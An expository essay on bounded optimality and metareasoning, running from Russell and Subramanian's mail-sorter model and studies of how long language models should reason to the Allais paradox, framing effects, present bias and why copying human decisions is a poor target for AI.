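Much early AI research aimed at calculative rationality. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought researchers should first make machines capable in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right about the early years. But engineers then had to speed up their programs by trial and error, with little theory to guide them. A design that is correct given unlimited time may also be a poor starting point for a fast one.

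In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined metalevel rationality, which he called "type II" rationality, as maximising expected utility after allowing for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. In chess with a time limit for each move, a type II agent would examine only the positions that lead it to the best move before the limit.

But choosing which positions to examine is also a computation that uses some of the same limited time, and it is often harder than choosing the move. Adding another level to decide how long to spend on that choice takes still more time. In practice, chess programs use simple rules to limit how far they look ahead, and these work well. Good himself proposed a fairly simple one. But a simple rule will sometimes pick the wrong positions to examine, so an agent that must deliberate optimally on every move cannot justify using it. The rule can be justified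 only by considering all the moves the program will ever have to make.

### Judging the program instead of the action

Bounded optimality takes that wider view. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, on average, as any other program its machine could run. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the best program is the l in L(M) that maximises

Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E), summed over every environment E in a chosen class.

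- M is the machine, with a fixed speed and memory.
- L(M) is the set of all programs that M can run.
- p(E) is the probability that the agent will find itself in environment E.
- V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E, including the consequences of any delay.

Perfect rationality maximises almost the same sum, but over every conceivable way of responding to what the agent perceives, including some that no program on M could carry out in time. Russell and Subramanian distinguish between computable behaviour, which some program produces eventually, and feasible behaviour, which some program on M produces at the right moment. For example, perfect chess play is computable but not feasible.

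A bounded-optimal program always exists, because a finite machine can run only finitely many different programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, so it can hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these play legal chess, and at least one of those has the best expected score against a given set of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian, who give this example, do not identify that program.

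The best program may still make bad moves, but any other program on the same machine would do worse overall, perhaps because avoiding those mistakes would take time from more important positions. Philosophers have made a similar shift in ethics, from judging individual acts by their consequences to judging general rules for acting. Daniel Dennett applied this approach to a philosophy department's PhD admissions and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating.

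Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When players with unlimited reasoning power play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both to betray each other in every round. Abraham Neyman showed that when the players are simple machines with few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds, there is also an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

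In his 2017 talk, Russell says that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded system, because it amounts to asking what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do. For him, the only sensible question is how to configure the agent so that it does best on average.

This goes too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, used to evaluate decisions, from a prescription for how to make them. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic, but no teacher would prescribe them to a child struggling with sums. Similarly, we can call a chess move a mistake even if the player could not have found a better one in time. Russell can fairly claim that, if "ought" implies "can", it would be wrong to call the player irrational for that mistake. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the principle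 in this connection. Russell's own definition needs some measure of how well actions turn out in order to rank the programs.

### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian did find the bounded-optimal program for a much simpler machine, which sorts mail. It scans the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If it has neither sorted nor rejected a letter before the next one arrives, it jams. The machine can run several recognition procedures, such as neural networks of different sizes, one after another. A signal announces each new letter, and the machine then acts on the best answer it has so far.

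They illustrate the mathematics with three procedures. A quick one takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2, which for the mail sorter means a 20% chance of picking the right bin. A middle one takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7. The best program depends on what kind of time pressure the machine is under:

| Time pressure | Best program | Expected value |
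|---|---|---|
| A known deadline at 6 seconds | Middle procedure alone | 0.50 |
| No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | Slow procedure alone | 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 |
| A deadline equally likely at any time in the first 10 seconds | Middle alone, or quick then middle | 0.25 |

A machine needs only one procedure if it has a known deadline or if each minute of delay loses a fixed amount of value, as when a taxi is waiting. With a known deadline, it should run the most accurate procedure that will finish in time. In the other case, it should run the procedure whose result is worth the most after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

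When the deadline is unpredictable, it can help to have a rough answer ready. If the machine runs the quick procedure and then the middle one, it has the quick answer after 2 seconds and the better one after 7. There is a 50% chance that the deadline falls between those times and a 30% chance that it falls later, so the expected value of running both is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the middle procedure alone has the same expected value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because quality in this example is proportional to running time. If the quick procedure had a quality of 0.3 instead, running it first would raise the total to 0.30, and no single procedure would do better than 0.25.

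Russell and Subramanian then simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 networks, whose accuracy rose steeply with running time and then levelled off. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew when letters arrived less regularly, because a machine running one long computation has no answer ready if the next letter comes early.

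### A weaker standard that is easier to meet

Very few programs are exactly optimal, and a small change to the machine can make an optimal program suboptimal. Computer scientists had already faced this problem when measuring the speed of algorithms. They usually ignore constant factors and look at how the running time grows as the problem gets bigger.

Russell and Subramanian do something similar. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every environment complexity n above n₀,

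V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n).

Here V* is a program's worst result across all environments of complexity n, and kM is the machine M running k times faster (or with k times the memory). The program may need the extra speed or memory to match other programs, but the same k must be enough however complex the environment becomes. Exhaustive chess search would typically fail this test as the board grows, because the speed-up it needs keeps increasing.

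With this relaxation, a designer can build a program that handles unknown deadlines. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, and runs them in that order. Whatever the true deadline t, one of these programs is designed for a deadline of at least t and less than 2t. Because each program's deadline is double the one before, running every program up to and including that one takes less than 4t, so a machine four times as fast finishes them all by t.

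With the three mail procedures, the combined program on the faster machine has the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the slow, accurate one after 2.75. On the original machine, quick-then-middle has its first answer after 2 seconds and its second after 7, so the combined program is never behind. The two are level only before 0.5 seconds, when neither has an answer, and between 2 and 2.75 seconds, when both have only the quick one. The combined program needs hardware four times as fast, which might be a trivial expense for a mail sorter and a ruinous one for a data centre. The definition also sets no upper limit on k, and Russell and Subramanian concede that an enormous k would make the result useless.

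### When is it worth thinking longer?

Metalevel rationality is too much to require of every decision, but a program can still benefit from choosing which computations to run. Rational metareasoning, which Russell developed with Eric Wefald, treats a computation like any other action, worth doing if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time it takes.

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give the formula, which in words is:

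value of a computation = (expected utility of the best action after the computation, averaged over its possible results) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of the computation).

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, updates its beliefs and repeats. When no computation has a positive value, it stops computing and acts. The weather forecast in the umbrella example was worth 6.4 for the same reason, but that information came from outside the agent.

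A chess player is choosing between two moves. She thinks move A gives her a 60% chance of winning and move B a 50% chance. If she studies B for a minute, there is a 25% chance that her estimate for B will rise to 80% and a 75% chance that it will fall to 40%. If it rises, she switches to B and gains 20 percentage points. Otherwise she plays A, as she would have done anyway. The expected improvement is 0.25 × 20, or 5 points. She should study B if using a minute of her clock lowers her chance of winning by 2 points, but play A at once if she is short of time and the minute lowers it by 8.

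She could spend the minute studying A instead, and her estimate might move to 70% or 50% with equal chances. That would gain her nothing, because even at 50% A is no worse than B, so neither result would give her a reason to switch. An agent that always thinks hardest about its favourite option can waste a lot of time confirming its choice.

An agent following this rule evaluates one computation at a time, so it can stop too early. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) points out that a computation's value also depends on the later computations it makes possible.

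Suppose the first minute on B can only move the estimate to 60% or 40%, with equal chances. Neither result beats A, so a player who judges each minute separately never starts. But if the estimate reaches 60%, a second minute might move it to 90% or 30%, again with equal chances, for an expected gain of 15 points. If each minute subtracts 2 points, the plan of studying B for one minute and continuing only if the estimate rises has an expected net gain of 4.5 points.

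Planning whole sequences of computations avoids this error but requires the heavy computation that made metalevel rationality impractical. Russell and Subramanian therefore see practical metareasoning methods as useful approximations, with no guarantee that they are optimal in any sense. Under bounded optimality, a designer can still choose among them by including only as much metareasoning as improves the program's average results.

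### Satisficing

To limit the time and effort spent thinking, Simon proposed a different method, which he called satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, considers its options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level. Simon at first regarded this as what people do "because they have not the wits to maximize", but the method is now used well beyond human psychology. Engineers who build classifiers, for example, may maximise accuracy while requiring only that running time and false alarms stay within acceptable limits.

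A machine needs some way to set its aspiration level, and the choice greatly affects the result. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, each flat's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each viewing costs 0.02. With an aspiration level of 0.5, the person accepts the first flat worth at least 0.5, which takes two viewings on average and yields an average of 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. A level of 0.95 takes an average of 20 viewings and yields only 0.575 after costs. The best level is 0.8, which takes an average of five viewings and yields 0.8 after costs.

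A satisficer with the right aspiration level therefore does as well as anyone could in this market, and calculating that level, 0.8, solves a small problem in bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian object that Simon gave no general method for designing agents. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they kept the rest of the design fixed. Russell and Subramanian's own work also uses satisficing. When delay reduces the value of an answer at a steady rate and no signal marks the deadline, their program of doubling time allowances needs an aspiration level to determine when to stop.

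### Which machine, and who finds the program?

Which program is bounded optimal depends on the machine. If the mail sorter ran twice as fast, with the deadline still equally likely at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slow procedure alone would be worth 0.455 and the middle one only 0.375, so the middle procedure would no longer be best. This dependence is less troubling than the choice of reference machine in Legg and Hutter's measure, because M is the actual computer that will run the program, and an engineer wants to know what is best for that computer. Russell and Subramanian also speculate that good designs will survive fairly wide changes in hardware, as long as the machine is neither tiny nor powerful enough to compute the ideal answer outright.

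The class of environments is harder to defend. A designer has to say which situations the agent will meet and how often, and a program that is optimal for regular mail may do badly in the week before Christmas. Learning can correct some of these errors, but Russell and Subramanian point out that a learning agent with a small memory may have no stable best program and may have to keep rewriting itself as its circumstances change.

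Finding the program may also be intractable. The sorter with 40 networks has about a trillion sequences to consider, even after the networks are put in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian's method needs only roughly a million steps because it avoids checking each sequence individually, but it relies on the sorter's simplicity. They expect exact bounded optimality to be hard to reach for larger classes of programs, and nobody could search all 2^(2^26) programs for their chess computer. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi report that Shlomo Zilberstein also considers bounded optimality difficult to achieve and prefers to work on optimal metareasoning.

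The work of deliberation has thus moved from the agent to its designer, who is also short of time. This is still progress, because a chess player spends time on metareasoning at every move, while a designer can spend a year on a program that will then make billions of decisions. But knowing that a best program exists doesn't help the designer find or recognise it. Outside simple cases like the mail sorter, bounded optimality is more useful for comparing programs than for writing them.

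### How long should a language model reason?

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, have made how much a machine should think an everyday engineering problem. Many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or part of a word) takes time and money to produce. More reasoning often improves the answer, but not always. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure of metareasoning, in which a model continues after the expected benefit no longer justifies the extra computation.

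Engineers can limit the number of tokens a model uses or penalize each one. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes both options, which resemble the mail sorter's fixed deadline and fixed time penalty. De Sabbata and colleagues took the second approach. They had a model write four chains of reasoning for each training question, and scored each chain by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. They then retrained the model on the chains that scored above average. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) then used 146 tokens per answer, compared with 215 for one trained by a standard method that rewards only correctness. Its accuracy was 63.5%, compared with 61.9% for the other model, a difference within the margin of error. The models were small even by 2024 standards, so the result is better evidence for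 the training method than for how current systems behave.

Models may limit their computation even when they aren't penalized for using more tokens. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families puzzles in which two of up to 16 variables determined an outcome. A model could test the pairs one by one or use each piece of evidence to eliminate pairs. As the number of variables grew, the models shifted towards elimination. They used it less when the logical rule meant that each piece of evidence ruled out few pairs. Hu and colleagues overstate this result when they call it compelling evidence that models use resources rationally, because they inferred how much computation the two strategies required instead of measuring it, and their best statistical model explained only a modest part of the variation in strategy.

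Dividing effort between problems seems to be much harder. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and had a single token budget for the whole exam. A good metareasoner would start with the questions that offer the most points for the least work. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and a question's points had almost no effect on how much reasoning it received. In one set of 10-question exams, about a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed to solve even with a much larger budget for that question alone.

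The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when hard, low-value questions came first than when easy, high-value ones did. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, when they divided the budget themselves than when the experimenters gave each question an equal share. On 5-question exams, they did slightly better on average when they divided it themselves. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort over more questions, but not over better ones. Five of the seven were open models with at most 32 billion parameters and the other two were preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so stronger systems may do better.

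Researchers are trying to train or build in the missing skill. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach models to predict how much work a problem will take and decide whether to attempt it, then train them further under a strict token limit. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that has an explicit step for deciding which work is worth doing next. It beat the comparison agents in every matched test at the main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. It also used more of its budget than they did, so some of the gain may have come from thinking longer rather than from better choices about what to think about.

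## In what sense are humans irrational?

Even the best program that a machine with limited time and memory can run will make some bad moves. People have the same limits, so a list of their mistakes does not by itself show that they are irrational. Whether they are depends largely on the kind of mistake, and the word "irrational" is often used for four different things.

- A random slip has no direction. Someone guessing the weight of suitcases is sometimes 2 kg too high and sometimes 2 kg too low, and the average of many guesses is close to the truth.
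- A systematic bias leans the same way each time, like a scale that reads 2 kg heavy. Averaging more readings does not reduce it.
- Inconsistent preferences are choices that conflict with one another, so that no single set of utilities fits them all.
- A false belief can lead to a terrible choice even when the person's preferences are consistent and their planning is faultless.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) simulates a driver whose only fault is a false picture of the road. The driver earns 100 points for reaching the destination and loses 100 for hitting a parked car. The road has two patches of ice, where the car slips sideways with a probability of 0.4. A driver who notices everything steers round both patches, while one with a strong tendency to overlook ice drives over them and risks hitting the parked cars. The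 second driver's plan would be good on a dry road, though an observer might think this driver doesn't mind crashing.

Evidence of inconsistency is also easy to misread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later reviews of experiments on cyclical preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) challenge psychologists' long-held view that such preferences are common and a sign of irrationality. The objection is that many of the experiments compared choices people made at different times, and wanting coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon is not inconsistent. The best-known evidence of inconsistency concerns a different condition of expected utility theory.

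### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised his paradox in 1952, with prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs. Game Theory 101's *The Allais Paradox* sets out the usual version, which has prizes of $1 million and $5 million. Suppose a lottery has 100 numbered tickets and each player draws one. The player chooses between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

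| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A because it makes them millionaires for certain. They also choose D because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million.

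Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(0) from both sides gives

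0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This reverses the inequality for A and B, so no utility function fits both choices, including Bernoulli's logarithmic curve. The website Read the Sequences points out, for a similar pair of gambles, that the falling value of extra money cannot explain the pattern.

The choices break a condition called independence, which is closely related to the substitutability condition in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If two lotteries give the same prize on some tickets, that prize should not affect which lottery a person prefers. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D.

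*The Noble Savage* (2010) reports that over half of Allais's respondents and about a third of its author's students chose the conflicting pair. The statistician Leonard Savage initially made the same choices, but after setting the options out by ticket number, he decided he had made a mistake. He compared himself to a car buyer who is about to add a radio for $93.85, then realises he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

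Allais drew the opposite conclusion. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) shows that he was writing about "the rational man", not the "real man", and meant the example as an objection to expected utility theory as a standard of rationality. Allais required rational people to rank their options, use objective probabilities where they exist, and never choose a lottery whose prospects are plainly worse, but he did not require them to satisfy independence. He thought a very prudent person could reasonably put special value on certainty, which only A offers.

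The philosopher Lara Buchak later developed a theory that permits the Allais choices, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. In her theory, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p². With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, this agent values A at 1 and B at 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. It values C at 0.0121 and D at 0.02, so the same rule leads it to choose A over B and D over C.

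Under this rule, the agent prefers A before it learns anything about its ticket, even though nothing it could learn would make it prefer A afterwards. Suppose it has chosen A and then learns that its ticket is one of the first eleven. B now offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it wants to switch. If its ticket is one of the other 89, A and B pay the same. Defenders of expected utility consider this a serious defect. The economist Mark Machina replied that they were assuming principles about choices over time that a rational person may reject. The dispute is still open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility as the standard for all rational preferences.

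### When the description changes the choice

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students were offered the same programmes, described by the number of deaths instead of the number of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first programme.

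Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as letting 400 die. Random mistakes cannot explain why the two groups chose differently, because they would pull both groups towards an even split, not move a majority from one option to the other.

Tversky and Kahneman explain it with prospect theory, which they had introduced in 1979. The theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each extra unit matters less than the one before. If the value of a gain or loss is proportional to the square root of its size, saving 200 lives for certain is worth √200, or 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. When the reference point is that nobody dies, 400 certain deaths score −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths scores −16.3. People therefore tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains but accept it when choosing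 between losses. Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with weights that exaggerate small chances and understate moderate and large ones. This helps to explain the Allais choices, because going from 100% to 99% feels like a bigger drop than going from 11% to 10%.

A further experiment by Tversky and Kahneman weakens the defence that people value certainty. When they offered one group a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the sure $30. A second group had a 25% chance of reaching a stage that offered the same two options. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% chose the "sure" $30. A third group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% preferred the $30. The second and third groups faced the same chances of winning the same amounts, since 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. A prudent person can value a guaranteed $30, but the $30 in the two-stage game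 was not guaranteed.

The clearest error came from a pair of decisions that people saw together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of the 150 people who answered, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The sure loss and the risky gain would have given a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. Only 3% chose that combination. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combinations already added up, all 86 picked the better one. In a version with smaller stakes, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60% still chose the worse combination.

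### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose someone can have $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days. One more day makes little difference at that distance, so they choose the $110. When they get a chance to change their mind on day 30, they take the $100 immediately, even though the amounts and dates haven't changed.

Ordinary impatience does not cause this reversal. Suppose a person multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor δ for each day of delay. At the start they compare 100δ³⁰ with 110δ³¹. On day 30 they compare 100 with 110δ, which is the same comparison with both sides divided by δ³⁰, so their preference cannot change. A common model of present bias adds a factor β, which reduces the value of everything later than today. If β = 0.8 and we ignore the small daily discount, the person first compares 80 with 88 and decides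 to wait. On day 30 they compare 100 with 88 and take the 100.

This can cost money. The same person might pay $1 at the start to exchange a claim on the $100 for a claim on the $110, and another $1 on day 30 to change back. They would then have the original $100 and be $2 poorer.

But a change of mind is not always an error, since an unexpected bill may arrive on day 30, or the person may have begun to doubt that the $110 will ever come. Experiments with money are also hard to interpret, because people may not spend cash on the day they receive it. Stronger evidence comes from people who try to restrict their own later choices. In Homer's story, Ulysses asks his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens. Tversky and Kahneman point out that such foresight is unusual. People who choose under one description of a problem are normally unaware that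 they would answer differently under another.

### How well the evidence has held up

Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on answers from fairly small groups, with 64 to 141 people per question. For one question, a version of the Allais problem, *Anomalies in expected utility theory* reports that 82% of participants preferred a sure prize of 2,400 to a gamble with a 1% chance of winning nothing.

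In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues repeated 17 of the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They scaled the amounts to local household incomes, so a prize of 2,000 Israeli pounds in 1979 became $4,000 for Americans. They put the questions in random order and used an attention check to exclude careless respondents. As in the original study, the money was hypothetical.

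When the researchers combined the countries' data, a clear majority chose the same option as in 1979 on 15 of the 17 questions. One of the other two had no clear majority in 1979 either. The real evidence for the theory comes from comparisons between pairs of questions. The researchers tested 13 of these, and 12 replicated. Ten, including the Allais comparison, replicated in every country. The other three tested whether people who avoid risk with gains seek it with losses, and one of these replicated in only 16% of countries. In 77% of the individual results, the effect was weaker than in 1979.

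Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these comparisons, but this figure overstates the support for it, because the theory also allows every pattern that expected utility allows. Stronger evidence comes from the 47% of choices that fitted prospect theory alone, compared with about 9% that fitted neither theory. If people followed expected utility apart from random slips that were equally likely in either direction, these two kinds of departure should be about equally common. The first was about five times as common as the second, which is consistent with a systematic bias.

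Individuals were less predictable than the averages. The most common number of comparisons in which a person's choices fitted prospect theory but not expected utility was five out of 13. Ruggeri's team also discusses an earlier single-country replication by Millroth and colleagues, in which the most common number was two and nobody showed all nine effects tested.

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the top one. Ruggeri's version used hypothetical money and prizes in the ratio of 2,400 to 2,500, so its success in 19 countries is compatible with failures in other experiments. In the related common-ratio effect, people who prefer a sure $30 to an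 80% chance of $45 switch to the larger prize when both probabilities are divided by four. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) used 14,909 observations from 39 articles and found that this effect also depends on the design of the experiment.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the Allais paradox. In laboratory experiments, Stecher et al. (2020) found that people mainly dislike the possibility of getting nothing, and found little or no evidence of a special attraction to certainty. Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, made the paradox disappear by splitting outcomes into separate parts.

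Weber's result still makes people look inconsistent. If listing the same prize in several parts is enough to change someone's choice, then the Allais paradox is at least partly a framing effect. Culture may also have affected the classic evidence, nearly all of which comes from choices between gambles with stated odds. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues found in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that culture influenced these choices more than choices people made from experience.

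### Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that researchers have judged people by whether they follow the rules of logic and probability in artificial problems, and should instead judge them by how well their methods work in the situations where people use them.

His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person considers the most reliable clue first, such as whether each city is a national capital. If the clue favours one city, the person chooses it and ignores the other clues. Otherwise they move on to the next clue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real data sets. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and was right in 71% of new cases, while regression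 used 7.7 and was right in 68%.

Regression did slightly better on the cases used to fit it. With limited data, a method that estimates many weights will fit some chance patterns in the sample, which cause errors on new cases. A simpler rule is less prone to this. Ignoring information can therefore improve accuracy as well as save time, but only when the best clue is much more informative than the rest or data are scarce.

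Gigerenzer also defends people who respond to framing, because a speaker's choice of words often carries information. Someone who calls a glass "half empty" is probably talking about a glass that used to be full, and a doctor who mentions the survival rate before the death rate may be hinting at a recommendation. A listener who takes the hint is reasoning well. This is a good point about conversation, but it applies less well to the disease problem, because Tversky and Kahneman told the students to assume that the figures were exact scientific estimates. It doesn't apply at all to the people who gave up $10 by treating two gambles separately, since they saw both gambles in full.

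### Anchoring as a good use of limited time

Some researchers accept that people are biased but argue that the mental effort saved justifies the errors. An essay on the website Edge suggests that expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for judging people, and that bounded optimality is a fairer one. In resource-rational analysis, researchers apply this idea to psychology by working out the best mental strategy given the time and effort thinking takes, and then checking whether people use it. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have used this method to explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number.

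In the classic 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Lieder and Griffiths assume that a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a nearby number, moving to it more readily if it seems more plausible than the current one. With enough steps, the anchor's influence disappears. On average, this influence shrinks by a roughly constant proportion with each step, so early steps remove much more error than later ones. Since every step takes the same amount of time, another step eventually improves the estimate too little to justify the time.

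For example, suppose an anchor is 32 units away from the best estimate. Each step halves the remaining error. The penalty is 3 points per step and 1 point per unit of error.

| Steps | Remaining error | Cost of steps | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

It is best to stop after three steps, when the estimate is still 4 units too close to the anchor. If each step deducts 6 points instead, the person should stop after two, and the bias doubles to 8. If the penalty for errors doubles while each step still deducts 3 points, a fourth step is worthwhile and the bias falls to 2. People do not know in advance how far the anchor is from the truth, so they may take the same three steps when it is 64 units away, which would leave an error of 8.

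Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues tested these predictions in follow-up experiments that charged people for time or for errors, and the bias changed in the predicted directions. But the theory is better at explaining why people stop adjusting too early than why they start from a number on a wheel.

The approach can also become too flexible, because a researcher who is free to choose how much effort thinking takes can make almost any mistake look efficient. Russell made a similar point in 2017, observing that "if you make enough assumptions" human mistakes follow from a program that is very well designed for human hardware. He accepted that some errors may have this explanation, but he thought a lot of human behaviour was "just a consequence of evolutionary accident". Evolution does not necessarily produce the best arrangement of a brain, so limited hardware does not imply an optimal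 program. Tversky and Kahneman also allowed that using the most obvious description of a problem can be a sensible way to save effort, but they thought prospect theory explained the details of their results better than general appeals to the effort of thinking.

The simulated drivers illustrate both possibilities. Banerjee and colleagues model a driver with limited attention who ignores whatever doesn't affect the plan. Ignoring a parked car on the far side of the road saves effort and does no harm, but ignoring ice to save effort puts the car at risk. A habit of ignoring ice formed in southern California, where ice is rare, might have been efficient there but dangerous in North Dakota.

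### Which errors survive these defences?

A standard of rationality for humans cannot require unlimited calculation, but it must still include a way to identify mistakes. Mongin finds one in Allais's writings. On his reading, people are rational if they choose according to general rules they are willing to defend. An experimenter can test for this by letting people choose, showing them the rules for and against their choices, and checking whether they keep acting on a rule they have rejected.

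By this test, the Allais choices were errors for Savage, who accepted independence and changed his answer, but they are not errors for someone who understands Buchak's rule, accepts its odd consequences and still wants the certain million. Random slips are errors that nobody would endorse, but preventing all of them would take more attention than most of them are worth. A false belief is excusable when the person had no good evidence against it, so the Californian who has never driven on ice has a better excuse than one who has just passed a warning sign.

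Anchoring is defensible when time is short, but not when someone has plenty of time, has a lot at stake, and knows that the starting number came from spinning a wheel. Present bias is an error when the person would have acted beforehand to prevent the later choice, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, and has learned nothing new since.

No defence makes the $10 loss a correct choice, because no sensible rule favours getting less money whatever happens. Considering gambles one at a time may still be a good habit for a busy person if such cases are rare, but that person should want to be corrected whenever correction takes little effort.

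The disease problem also remains an example of irrationality, though a less clear one. Buchak's theory doesn't justify the conflicting choices, because it gives the same value to the same outcomes and probabilities however someone describes them. Mental effort doesn't justify them either, since subtracting 200 from 600 takes very little. But nobody can point to a better answer that everyone would accept. Tversky and Kahneman found that people who notice this kind of conflict are often unsure how to resolve it. At least one of the two majority choices has to change for the answers to be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't determine which.

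## Why is copying human behaviour a poor target for AI?

Some human errors remain errors under every defence of human rationality, and a machine that copied people perfectly would make them too. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair of gambles, 73% of people chose a combination that left them $10 worse off than another available combination, whatever the outcome. A machine with the same habits would make that choice 73% of the time, and its designers could truthfully report that it matched the human data.

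The general argument runs as follows:

1. We want machines that achieve good ends.
2. Human behaviour departs from the behaviour that would best achieve those ends.
3. A perfect copy of human behaviour reproduces the departures.
4. So a perfect copy is not the machine we want, and making a copy more faithful does not always make it better.

In his 2017 talk, Russell said that Kahneman and Tversky's experiments show people falling short of classical rationality but do not settle what AI researchers should aim for. "We're not aiming to copy humans," he said, and he saw no reason to assume that nature had found the best way to configure a human brain.

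The first premise has exceptions, because some AI systems are meant to behave like people. A chess beginner may want an opponent that blunders like a beginner, and an architect testing a fire exit wants a simulated crowd that panics like a real one.

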